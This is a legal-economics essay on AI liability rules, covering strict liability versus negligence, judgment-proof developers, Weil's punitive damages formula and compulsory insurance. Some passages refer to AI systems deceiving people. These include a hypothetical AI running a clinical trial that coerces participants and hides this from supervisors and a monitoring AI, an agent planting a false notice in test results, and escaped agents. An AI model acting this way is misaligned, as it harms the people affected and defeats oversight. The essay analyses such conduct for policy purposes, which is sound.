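Ben-Shahar (2005) argues that liability law weakens manufacturers' incentive to learn more about the dangers of products already in use. He begins with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a clinical trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. The *Wall Street Journal* expected the withdrawal to lead to many lawsuits. A trial like this can protect future patients, but it also gives past patients evidence for their claims. An AI company faces a similar choice when deciding whether to study how a popular chatbot affects its users' mental health.

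### Would companies avoid creating evidence?

In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner traced such incentives to the rules on causation. A victim of a toxic product has to prove both that it can cause her illness and that it did. If the manufacturer never tests the product, she may have no evidence, so not testing protects the company. Ramakrishnan, who draws on Wagner's article, expects the problem to be at least as bad with AI. Regulators press companies in other dangerous industries to test their products and disclose the results, but AI developers face much less of that pressure.

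Events in 2026 showed that a developer's disclosures can help the party suing it. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own account of the Hugging Face break-in.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve this problem, even though a company's knowledge would no longer decide whether it was liable. Evidence that a company knew about a danger could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. Evidence of causation would become more damaging than it is now, because a victim who could prove causation would have proved most of her case.

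The search example supports him, at least in some circumstances. Suppose that victims can prove that the model caused their injuries 30 per cent of the time if the developer never searches, and 90 per cent of the time if it does, because its records help them. Under strict liability, a developer that does not search expects to pay 0.3 × $100 million, or $30 million. If it searches, it pays $20.6 million for the search and any fix, and expects to pay 0.9 × $40 million, or $36 million, for flaws that it misses. The total is $56.6 million, so it does not search, and it would not do so even if the search were free.

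Under negligence with a duty to search, the same developer expects to pay $30 million if it does nothing and $20.6 million if it searches, so it searches. The records do not hurt its defence, because they also prove that it was careful. But if victims could prove causation only 20 per cent of the time, none of the rules would make it search. If the court excused unknown hazards, negligence would be no better than strict liability at making it search. Ramakrishnan's argument therefore depends on courts being willing to blame companies for failing to investigate.

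His own example is how a developer releases a model. If customers use it through the developer's servers, the developer can log what they do. If the developer publishes the weights, it has no such logs, and victims will find it harder to show which model a criminal used. Under either rule, this gives developers a reason to choose the more dangerous kind of release. But negligence also gives them a reason against it that strict liability does not, because a court is more likely to find a developer careless if it published the weights without a good reason.

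This is a serious objection to a strict liability statute that covers published weights. It matters less to the existing common law rule, which is unlikely to apply to publishing weights, and it matters least when a model escapes during testing. A developer running tests on its own servers may still prefer to keep few logs, but it needs many logs to find out whether the model works. A legislature could also reverse the burden of proof by requiring a company with no records to show that its model was not responsible. That would be fairly easy to apply to a company's own tests but much harder to apply to published weights, since several developers might have released models capable of the same attack.

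*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about records, and argues that developers who document their safety work reduce their exposure to liability. It cites research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough documentation can help a company defend itself and obtain insurance. As an example of what can happen without such documentation, it cites research finding that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster had encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

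Their argument works best under negligence, where a company can use its records to show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, those records would not defeat a claim for compensation, but the company might still use them to persuade an insurer to charge less or a jury not to award punitive damages.

### What lawsuits bring to light

Negligence suits can also produce information that nobody would otherwise publish. To prove carelessness, the plaintiff's lawyers must find out what tests the company ran, which warnings it ignored and why it chose one design over another. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue for negligence on this ground in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022). Under strict liability, lawyers have less reason to investigate these questions. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and several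 studies that found reputational damage deterred companies more than the money they had to pay.

The information may also matter to insurers. Lando, in *Two advantages of the negligence rule*, suggests that under strict liability a victim who saw what the injurer did may have no reason to report it, since the injurer's conduct does not affect her claim. The injurer's insurer then finds it harder to learn how careful its customer was.

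Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force but does not think it is decisive. It seems unfair to make an injured person spend more on her case so that the public can learn from it. He also points out that plaintiffs have another reason to investigate, because they need evidence of serious wrongdoing to win punitive damages. The families suing OpenAI over suicides have alleged that it rushed its safety tests, and they would probably have looked for evidence of this under strict liability too.

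The public also learns less if a case ends before trial. The companies in Garcia settled before a jury heard the evidence about how they designed and tested their chatbots.

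## What happens when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay?

The search example assumed that the developer could pay $1 billion if its model did that much harm. A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard analysis. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm the same as one that does $30,000, because either would take everything he has.

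Under strict liability, people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. They also take up dangerous activities they would avoid if they had to pay in full. Shavell gives the example of an electric company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. Negligence gives such a company a stronger reason to be careful, because enough care removes its liability altogether, while under strict liability care only makes an accident less likely.

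### A developer worth $300 million

Suppose the developer in the search example is worth $300 million. An accident would do $1 billion of harm, but the developer can lose at most $300 million.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without search | Developer's expected cost with search | Does it search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $30 million | $32.6 million | No |
| Negligence with a duty to search | $30 million | $20.6 million | Yes |

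Under strict liability, a developer that does not search has a 10 per cent chance of losing all of its $300 million, an expected loss of $30 million. If it searches, it spends $20.6 million on the search and any fix and still has a 4 per cent chance of losing the $300 million, which brings its expected cost to $32.6 million. So it stops searching, although the search would still save $39.4 million on average once the victims' losses are counted.

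With these figures, negligence with a duty to search has an advantage over strict liability only if the developer is worth between $206 million and about $343 million. A developer in that range searches under negligence but not under strict liability. A richer developer searches under both rules, and a poorer one searches under neither.

Limited assets also affect whether a developer releases a model. If a model would earn $80 million but has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in harm, a developer rich enough to pay in full would face $100 million of expected liability under strict liability and would hold the model back. A developer worth $300 million would expect to pay only $30 million, so it would release the model.

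Economists disagree about how well negligence does in this comparison. If the developer pays for the search out of its $300 million, only $280 million is left to compensate victims after an accident, so the victims in effect pay for part of the search. Searching then costs the developer $31.8 million on average, still slightly more than not searching. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that when precautions are paid for in this way, strict liability can produce more care than negligence. van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, reply that a company acting for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends to keep it out of victims' reach, so every dollar it spent on safety would cost the shareholders a full dollar.

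### One trillion dollars or five

The leading frontier developers are worth far more than $300 million, but the worst accidents could also do far more than $1 billion of harm. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of a trillion dollars of property damage. The other is considerably more profitable but carries a 1 per cent risk of five trillion dollars of damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and even a modest chance of avoiding liability is worth a lot to a company that would otherwise go bankrupt.

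In his second, more detailed example, a developer with assets of $5 billion might cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
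| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer picks the basic programme, even though the comprehensive one is by far the best for society as a whole. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the two better programmes. This is true of the advanced programme. If the court accepts it as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and avoids liability, rather than losing an expected $60 million with the basic programme. Even if the developer is unsure how the court will rule, it will choose the advanced programme as long as it thinks its chance of being cleared is above 60 per cent.

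The Learned Hand formula would require the comprehensive programme, because spending an extra $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. But the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $60 million, so it would rather install the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. A court might therefore get more safety by demanding less, an awkward result for a rule whose appeal is that courts can set the right standard.

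Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability could weaken the influence of a company's chief lawyer. Under negligence, the lawyer can tell the board that following the best safety practices offers some protection against ruin. Strict liability removes that argument, so more decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about these risks. This is plausible, though he offers no evidence for it from AI companies, and the argument is strongest for dangers familiar enough to have best practices.

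### How companies have avoided paying

In 1973 the American company Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small firm owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust soon covered the plant's floor, and fumes occasionally stopped traffic nearby. In 1975 the federal Environmental Protection Agency decided that the plant had to be dismantled and fined the firm $3.8 million. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that the firm was worth $32 at the time and never paid.

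Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) looked for this behaviour across the American economy in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*. They studied hazards that take years to cause disease, such as workplace carcinogens. The delay gives a company time to move the dangerous work to a separate firm with few assets. They used regression analysis, a statistical method for separating the influence of different factors, to study the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. According to Alberini and Austin's summary, many small firms entered the industries with the highest potential liability after the law became stricter about workers' long-term illnesses. Ringleb and Wiggins link the change to new liability rules in the early 1970s. The pattern is what one would expect if large companies set up small firms to escape lawsuits, but counts of new firms do not show that they did.

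Alberini and Austin tested whether strict liability made chemical spills less harmful. The number of American states whose laws for cleaning up polluted sites imposed strict liability on polluters rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. The researchers used federal records to count the people injured in spills at industrial plants in all 50 states and Washington, DC, over those nine years. The average was 13 per state per year. They adjusted for the amount of industry, plant size, the hazardous waste produced and other differences between states.

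In the first results, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as similar states that required negligence. When the researchers allowed for fixed differences between states, the gap shrank to about 40 per cent. However, states that had already had many spills and injuries were more likely to adopt strict liability, so the accidents may have led to the law. The researchers therefore estimated how likely each state was to adopt strict liability, given its past spills, politics and other characteristics, and used that estimate in place of the actual law. Strict liability was then associated with about half as many injuries, though changes over time that affected every state offset part of the difference. Among the states with strict liability, injuries also fell by about 10 per cent over five years.

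Alberini and Austin also looked at plant size. In states with strict liability, a 1 per cent increase in the number of plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with a 1.24 per cent increase in injuries, and the number of larger plants made no difference. In states that required proof of negligence, a 1 per cent increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73 per cent more injuries. They think strict liability may have led larger companies to pass risky work to smaller ones. In the abstract of a later version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, they say more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but that their number did not necessarily grow.

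So strict liability seems to have reduced the overall harm from spills, even though some companies probably avoided the liability. This conclusion depends on how well the researchers predicted which states would change their laws. The records usually did not identify the company responsible for a spill, and a plant with few employees may belong to a rich company. The study also covers only chemicals that everyone knew to be dangerous, so it provides little evidence on whether strict liability makes companies look for unknown hazards.

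Oil shipping is a more direct example of companies rearranging their assets. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for spills in American waters. According to van ’t Veld and colleagues, some oil companies responded by shipping less in their own vessels, and a Texas trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, and bear the risk, for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners prepared to put each tanker into a separate company, so that they could lose only one ship to a spill. Single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. Most of those years came before the Act, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

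A frontier developer would find it harder to avoid liability by operating through a tiny company, because training a model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power. But it could run its most dangerous tests in a subsidiary that rents computers and owns almost nothing. The parent company would have a good chance of protecting its own assets, since courts rarely make shareholders pay a company's debts.

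Shavell discusses one remedy, which is to make richer parties pay if they have some control over the company that caused the harm. Several AI developers work closely with much larger technology companies. In a suit filed against OpenAI in December 2025, which Ramakrishnan cites, the plaintiff alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. Extending liability to such partners would raise the amount available to victims, perhaps by a lot. It would not help with a catastrophe that could bankrupt Microsoft too, or one that left no courts operating.

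### Weil's punitive damages formula

Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe before it happens. He calls this an uninsurable risk, meaning that the harm would be too large for any company or insurer to compensate, or would make a lawsuit impossible. When a model causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages (damages beyond compensation, awarded to punish or deter) for the larger risk the developer had taken.

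*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the participants very ill. The developer is in a sense lucky, because a single trial exposed the system's tendency to deceive people before the system could do something worse.

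Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- N is the expected harm from uninsurable risks that the developer created, which is the chance of each catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm of the kind that the developer could pay for.
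- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected with the uninsurable risk. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 per cent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of the same measure over all the harm in CT.

Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. Each plaintiff suffered a hundredth of the compensable harm, and EP / EA is 1 if all the injuries are equally closely connected with the catastrophe. In that case, each plaintiff receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

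If the injuries differ, the formula divides the money unequally. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the participants, and the other 50 fell ill because it made a simple arithmetic mistake about doses. Preventing deception would do a lot to prevent a catastrophe (EP is 1), and preventing such mistakes would do little (EP is 0.2). The average is 0.6, so each person the system deceived receives about $33.3 million and each victim of the mistake about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, because the last part of the formula only divides the total among the victims and does not reduce it, even when none of the injuries has much to do with the catastrophe.

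The effect on a rich developer could be large. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, it expects the trial to go wrong in this way, and a $500 million safeguard would halve both the injuries and the risk of catastrophe. Without punitive damages, it expects to lose $10 million in compensation and another $100 million from a 0.2 per cent chance of losing everything. The safeguard would save it only $55 million, so it would not buy it. If it also expects to pay $2 billion in punitive damages, the safeguard would save it more than $1 billion.

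That calculation treats the smaller accident as certain. If the trial had only a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, the developer would expect beforehand to pay a tenth of $2 billion, which is too little to match the risk. The formula corrects for this if the court takes CT literally as expected harm. CT then falls from $10 million to $1 million, each award rises to $200 million, and the total comes to $20 billion. But Weil also suggests that a court could calculate CT from the harm the system actually did, which would bring the total back to $2 billion and leave the developer paying too little on average.

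Punitive damages for a near miss can themselves make a developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full award. A developer worth $5 billion, for example, cannot pay $20 billion.

### Estimating a risk nobody has measured

To estimate N, Weil would rely on experts who test AI models for dangerous abilities. For each way a model might cause a catastrophe, they would use one set of tests to estimate the chance that it is able to, and another to estimate the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harm across these routes gives a minimum for N, since there may be routes that nobody tested. The experts could also consider general warning signs, such as a tendency to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down.

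N is what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the model, using the information the developer had or should have had. Foreseeability therefore matters again when damages are calculated. A developer would pay for a catastrophe that experts could imagine and roughly estimate, and perhaps something extra for general warning signs. It would pay nothing for one that no reasonable person would have considered, even if it had very nearly happened.

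Weil calls the estimate "a formidable epistemic challenge" but points out that regulators have to make one too, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. A jury would make the estimate later, after a particular model has failed in a particular way. He told Filan that juries need not be very accurate, because developers will still expect to pay roughly the right amount if the errors are too high as often as they are too low.

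This is a good reply about ordinary errors, but nobody can check whether estimates of something that has never happened are too high or too low on average. In the clinical trial example, an expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent would support $200 million in punitive damages, and one who put it at 2 per cent would support $20 billion. Each side would probably find an expert to suit it. The jury might also find it hard to estimate the risk as it looked before the clinical trial began, having just heard how the model deceived sick people.

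### Preventing only the small accidents

A developer facing such awards might concentrate on avoiding the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do little to prevent a catastrophe. It could, for example, keep its models out of medicine while giving them control of its own research.

The formula partly prevents this if the court measures CT in advance. Suppose the developer cuts the chance of the trial going wrong from 10 per cent to 5 per cent without making a catastrophe any less likely. CT falls by half, so the award after an accident doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, and the developer would still pay $2 billion on average, again assuming that it could pay. If the court used the actual harm instead, the award would stay at $2 billion and the expected cost would fall from $200 million to $100 million, so the developer would profit from preventing only the small accident. Under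 either method, a developer that eliminated small accidents would never pay punitive damages.

Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if a catastrophe is unlikely to be preceded by smaller accidents, which he calls warning shots. He also accepts that the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents may do little to prevent large ones, but he sees no strong reason to think either problem is likely. The escaped agents of 2026 give his view some support because they misbehaved alarmingly without causing catastrophic harm. But most of those incidents caused no physical injury, so they might not have led to a successful claim in which a court could award punitive damages. A model that concealed its aims well enough to cause a catastrophe might also be good at avoiding small accidents that would reveal them.

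### Would American law allow it?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for very bad conduct. The Second Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, requires an evil motive or "reckless indifference to the rights of others". Recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so it requires more foresight than negligence does. A developer that could not have known of the danger was not reckless, and it can be strictly liable without having done anything wrong.

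Weil agrees that plaintiffs could seldom prove malice or recklessness in AI cases. He would drop that requirement because the economic reason for punitive damages is that compensation alone deters too little, which can be true of a careful company as well as a reckless one. State courts have the power to make this change, as do legislatures, but it would be a big one. Most people think of punitive damages as punishment, and it seems wrong to punish a company that behaved reasonably. The objection is weaker if we treat the money as a charge for imposing a risk on other people, but then it is hard to see why 100 patients should receive $20 million each. In his original paper, Weil suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

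The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In BMW v Gore (1996), a doctor in Alabama discovered that BMW had sold him a repainted car as new. He won $4,000 in compensation and, after an appeal, $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held that an award 500 times the compensation was so excessive that it violated the company's right to due process. Judges must consider how blameworthy the conduct was and how the award compares with the harm and with the civil penalties for similar conduct. In State Farm v Campbell (2003), the Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful.

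The $20 million that Weil would award to someone who suffered $100,000 of harm is 200 times the compensation. His best precedent is probably TXO v Alliance Resources (1993), in which the Court allowed $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000. A company had tried to cheat others out of oil and gas royalties, and several of the judges considered how much the scheme would have cost its victims if it had worked. In Gore, the Court confirmed that judges may compare an award with both the harm that occurred and the harm that was likely to occur. A plaintiff could therefore argue that $2 billion is reasonable compared with a possible loss of $1 trillion.

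But the company in TXO had acted in bad faith, and its scheme threatened the people who were suing. Weil would charge the developer mainly for the danger to people outside the lawsuit. In Philip Morris v Williams (2007), the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the case, although it may consider the danger to them when deciding how blameworthy the company was. A statute that set out the formula in advance would address one of the Court's concerns in Gore, that companies should have fair notice of the penalties they face, but it would not remove the limit on the ratio. Weil's proposal would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge even if a legislature adopted it.

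### Compulsory insurance

Companies often insure against liabilities they could not pay themselves, but a judgment-proof company has little reason to. If the person with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought full cover for a $100,000 loss, 70% of his premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. In the search example, the developer worth $300 million would pay $100 million for full cover if it skipped the search, but would lose only $30 million on average if it went uninsured.

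A legislature could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the developer searched, it will charge about $100 million without the search and $40 million with it. The developer will then search, because searching costs it $60.6 million altogether, which is less than $100 million. With the premium to pay, the developer also will not release the model if it would earn only $55 million.

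If the insurer cannot check whether the developer searched, compulsory insurance can make things worse. The premium is the same either way, so the developer saves $20.6 million by not searching. Without insurance, a developer worth $500 million would search under strict liability, because its expected cost is $40.6 million with the search and $50 million without it. Shavell's example is a power company that stops training its workers properly because its insurer cannot tell how well they are trained. An insurer can find out whether an AI developer hired outside testers, but it may be much harder to judge whether they looked for the right dangers.

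Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, and he was still advocating this in a talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February. To release a model, a developer would have to convince an insurer that the model was safe enough to cover, or persuade investors to put up enough money to do without insurance. This would bring in someone more cautious than the developer and make the developer pay for the risk from the day of release. That would be especially useful if the developer did not believe its model was dangerous.

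Weil told Filan in 2024 that insurance policies tended to top out at about $10 billion, a hundredth of the harm in Weil's example of a catastrophe. He would treat harm above that level as uninsurable and address it through punitive damages, unless a developer showed that it could buy more cover. A $100 billion policy, for example, would raise that threshold to $100 billion. But some states, including California and New York, do not allow companies to insure against punitive damages. Unless their legislatures changed that rule, insurers there would have no financial reason to worry about the largest risks.

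A simpler rule would require every developer to have a minimum amount of money. Shavell objects that this can exclude companies that ought to be allowed to operate. If a chemical plant has a small chance of doing several million dollars of damage, the expected harm may be only $100,000. A company willing to pay that much should be able to run the plant, even if it has less than $2 million. The objection is less convincing for a model that might do a trillion dollars of damage, since the expected harm could be more than a small developer is worth.

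### AI exclusions

Some insurers are moving to exclude AI risks from their coverage. Verisk writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry. Since January 2026, it has offered optional clauses that let insurers exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI under general business liability policies. For policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use or development of AI.

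AI can still be insured despite these clauses. Insurers can choose whether to use Verisk's wording, and some sell separate cover for AI failures. An exclusion may even help, because a company that has to buy a separate policy will have to answer questions about its AI systems, which it might not be asked under a general policy. But the exclusions suggest that insurers find the risk hard to price. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having accidents at once, and one flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. Anthropic has also warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

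If insurers refuse to cover frontier models, a law that requires insurance in effect bans their release, except by developers rich enough to insure themselves. Weil would accept that result for a model whose developer cannot persuade anyone that it is safe. But an insurer may refuse because it has evidence of danger or because it has no evidence either way, and the law would treat both refusals alike.

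### The Price-Anderson scheme

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large reactor must now buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, the total available is a little over $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation. After a sufficiently serious release of radiation, operators also cannot defend themselves by arguing that they were not negligent, so they face something close to strict liability up to the limit. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

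Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a possible model for AI. Kierans and colleagues also think a government could copy from it by offering limited liability to developers that adopt rigorous safety standards and have them certified. They acknowledge that a liability limit doesn't reduce the harm an accident can do.

Weil rejects the nuclear liability model for AI. In his view, regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the law can leave safety to them and use liability mainly to compensate victims. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst accidents, which gives them a reason to find out.

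The search example supports him. If the law limited a rich developer's liability to $300 million, its expected costs would be $30 million without the search and $32.6 million with it, the same as if it had only $300 million, so it would stop searching. The limit does less damage if a regulator can order the search, but a regulator can do that only if it has some idea what the developer should look for.

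The nuclear scheme's shared fund may be more useful for AI than its limit on liability. Each operator can lose money because of another's accident, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Frontier developers understand one another's technology better than most regulators or insurers do, and a similar fund would give them a reason to share what they know about new hazards. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with about 95 reactors. If five developers each promised $10 billion, the fund would raise $50 billion, a twentieth of the loss in Weil's example. An accident large enough to need the whole fund might also destroy much of the value of the companies that had promised to pay.

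## Would strict liability suppress useful AI?

Strict liability could suppress useful AI because a developer would have to pay for all the harm its model does but would collect only part of the benefit. Some of the benefit is externalised, meaning that it goes to people who do not pay for it. If a doctor uses a chatbot to recognise an infectious disease early, the patient's neighbours are less likely to catch it, but they pay the developer nothing.

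In an earlier example, strict liability led a developer to hold back a model that would earn it $80 million but had an expected harm of $100 million. If people who pay nothing would gain another $50 million, that decision is a mistake, because the release would do $130 million of good. If they would gain only $10 million, the developer is right to hold back. A court applying the Learned Hand formula can count these people's loss as part of the burden of not releasing the model. In principle, then, negligence law would treat the release as negligent only in the second case.

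Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, explains the choice between strict liability and negligence by whether people endanger one another to a similar degree and how far an activity's risks and benefits go to outsiders. Strict liability suits an activity like keeping a tiger, which endangers the neighbours without benefiting them, while negligence suits an activity that helps strangers about as much as it endangers them. Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, goes further and argues that the type of benefit a defendant seeks, private or public, determines which liability rules apply. A frontier developer is hard to classify on either view because it works for profit but its models may help many people who are not its customers.

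Ramakrishnan applies Hylton's point to AI. He thinks that general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit outsiders, as computers and the internet have, and that defenders of strict liability for AI often ignore this.

### A tutor, a diagnosis and a question about medicine

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that he can break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. Ramakrishnan finds it implausible that the developer should be liable just because the model's lessons made the theft possible. Such liability might lead the developer to limit what the model teaches all users, most of whom are honest. The example is an objection to a general rule of strict liability for all harm. The existing rule for abnormally dangerous activities would not cover the theft, because the loss is purely financial.

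His second example is a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies. If the chatbot had plainly made something up, he accepts that the developer perhaps ought to pay without proof of fault. But no doctor or machine is always right. Suppose a chatbot saves 1,000 patients whom doctors would have misdiagnosed, and misleads doctors about 100 others, who die. A strictly liable developer pays for the 100 deaths, but its only reward for saving the 1,000 is what hospitals pay to use the chatbot.

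In the third example, a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most people ask this to avoid an overdose, but a few intend to harm themselves. A developer that must pay whenever somebody misuses the answer will train its model to refuse more often than is good for users. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's published principles for its models, which contrast frank information with "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". A strictly liable developer might also sell only to businesses, since some members of the public will have mental health problems.

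Negligence can have the same effect on a smaller scale, because juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan answers that judges can rule out whole categories of negligence claim in advance. For instance, courts have held that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences. Judges have fewer ways to make such exceptions under strict liability.

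### Misuse and unforeseen failures

The tutor and the medicine question are cases of misuse, and the wrong diagnosis is a familiar kind of mistake. In all three, the developer knows which ability creates the danger and can restrict it, but it cannot do that with a failure nobody has foreseen. The developer whose agent hid a false maintenance notice in its test results had no particular answer to block. Strict liability would have made the whole test more expensive, so the developer might have searched longer, used a less capable agent or cancelled the test. Some of those responses would also be a loss to society, but none would stop a model from answering questions about medicine.

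A more general objection is that insurance is difficult to buy, and this applies at least as strongly to unforeseen failures. Ramakrishnan cites O'Neil v Crane (2012), in which California's Supreme Court refused to hold valve and pump manufacturers liable for harm from asbestos parts that other companies supplied. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against "unknowable risks and hazards" in every product that someone might use with its own. A general-purpose model has more possible uses than a valve, and other companies often modify it. But the people it injures cannot easily insure against unknowable hazards either.

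Strict liability might also discourage tests that are useful to outsiders. The tests behind the Hugging Face break-in measured how well OpenAI's models can hack, which other companies and governments want to know. Since the existing rule is most likely to cover an escape during testing, a developer could respond by testing less and releasing models it understands less well. A statute that treated testing and release alike would avoid this, because the developer would have to pay for harm caused after release by dangers it missed in testing.

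### Could subsidies reward the benefits?

Shavell accepts that some activities benefit outsiders but thinks the right response in principle is to combine strict liability with subsidies. In the first example, a $50 million grant for releasing the model would make the release worth $130 million to the developer, which would then release it and pay for any harm. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes, and notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies. He calls it a badly targeted subsidy to excuse developers from paying for some of the harm they cause, since this is worth most to the developer whose model does the most damage.

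Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change the incentive to block a particular answer. For example, a user might request code that an engineer could use to test a network and a criminal could use to attack one. If the average answer is worth $20 to the user, earns the developer $1 and does $5 of harm to other people, the developer should provide the code. But under strict liability it loses an average of $4 per answer, so it blocks the request. A government grant of $100 million makes no difference if the company receives it either way. Only a payment of more than $4 per answer would work, and an official would have to set a different figure for every kind of question. The government could instead reimburse developers after they lost in court, but Ramakrishnan points out that this would be a public compensation scheme, and an injured person should not have to sue a company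 to use it.

The developer could also charge more. A user who values the code at $20 would presumably pay $6 for it. In Powell v Fall (1880), an English case about a dangerous machine, the judge said that if the machine's earnings could not cover the damage it did, the public would be better off without it. This argument works well when users get most of the benefit and the developer can charge for each type of request. It works less well when most of the benefit goes to outsiders, or when everybody pays the same monthly subscription. Ramakrishnan adds that real markets do not always keep valuable products on sale, citing vaccines, whose production recovered after legislation protected manufacturers from lawsuits.

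For failures that nobody foresaw, the case for subsidies is stronger than Ramakrishnan's reply suggests. Liability for them is a cost of releasing the model as a whole, so a grant for releasing it can offset that cost without officials having to value each answer. The government would still have to estimate the total benefit to outsiders, which is hard for a technology with so many uses. Weil doubts that developers need much help, because they will have strong reasons to invest even after paying for the harm if AI is as valuable as its supporters expect. That is plausible for a company with large revenues but not for one that gives its model away.

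### Strict liability for dangerous capabilities

A legislature could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities and leave tutoring and diagnosis to negligence law. Ramakrishnan questions this proposal using three abilities. Attacking a power grid presumably counts as abnormally dangerous, and finding flaws in simple code presumably does not. Finding flaws in sophisticated code is harder to classify, because a criminal could use the flaws to plan an attack, while a software company could fix them. What counts as sophisticated will also change as programmers and models improve.

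A model with a clearly dangerous ability may still be worth releasing. Ramakrishnan argues that if criminals already have good hacking models, another one may help defenders more than attackers. He cites a 2024 statement by the US government's cybersecurity agency that security experts generally think publishing security tools does more good than harm, but acknowledges that it is still unclear whether this holds for AI models. A negligence court could consider the evidence on both sides, whereas under strict liability the developer would pay for attacks that used its model and receive nothing for those it helped to prevent.

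A harm threshold, such as the one in the proposed ARCH Act, might draw a clearer line. A court could borrow the figures in California's frontier AI law and ask whether a capability might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The power grid attack would be above the line, and finding flaws in simple code would usually be below it. Finding flaws in sophisticated code would still be hard to classify, because one flaw in a widely used operating system could let an attacker do billions of dollars of damage. This version of the threshold also works only if somebody has identified the capability, so it does little for unknown hazards.

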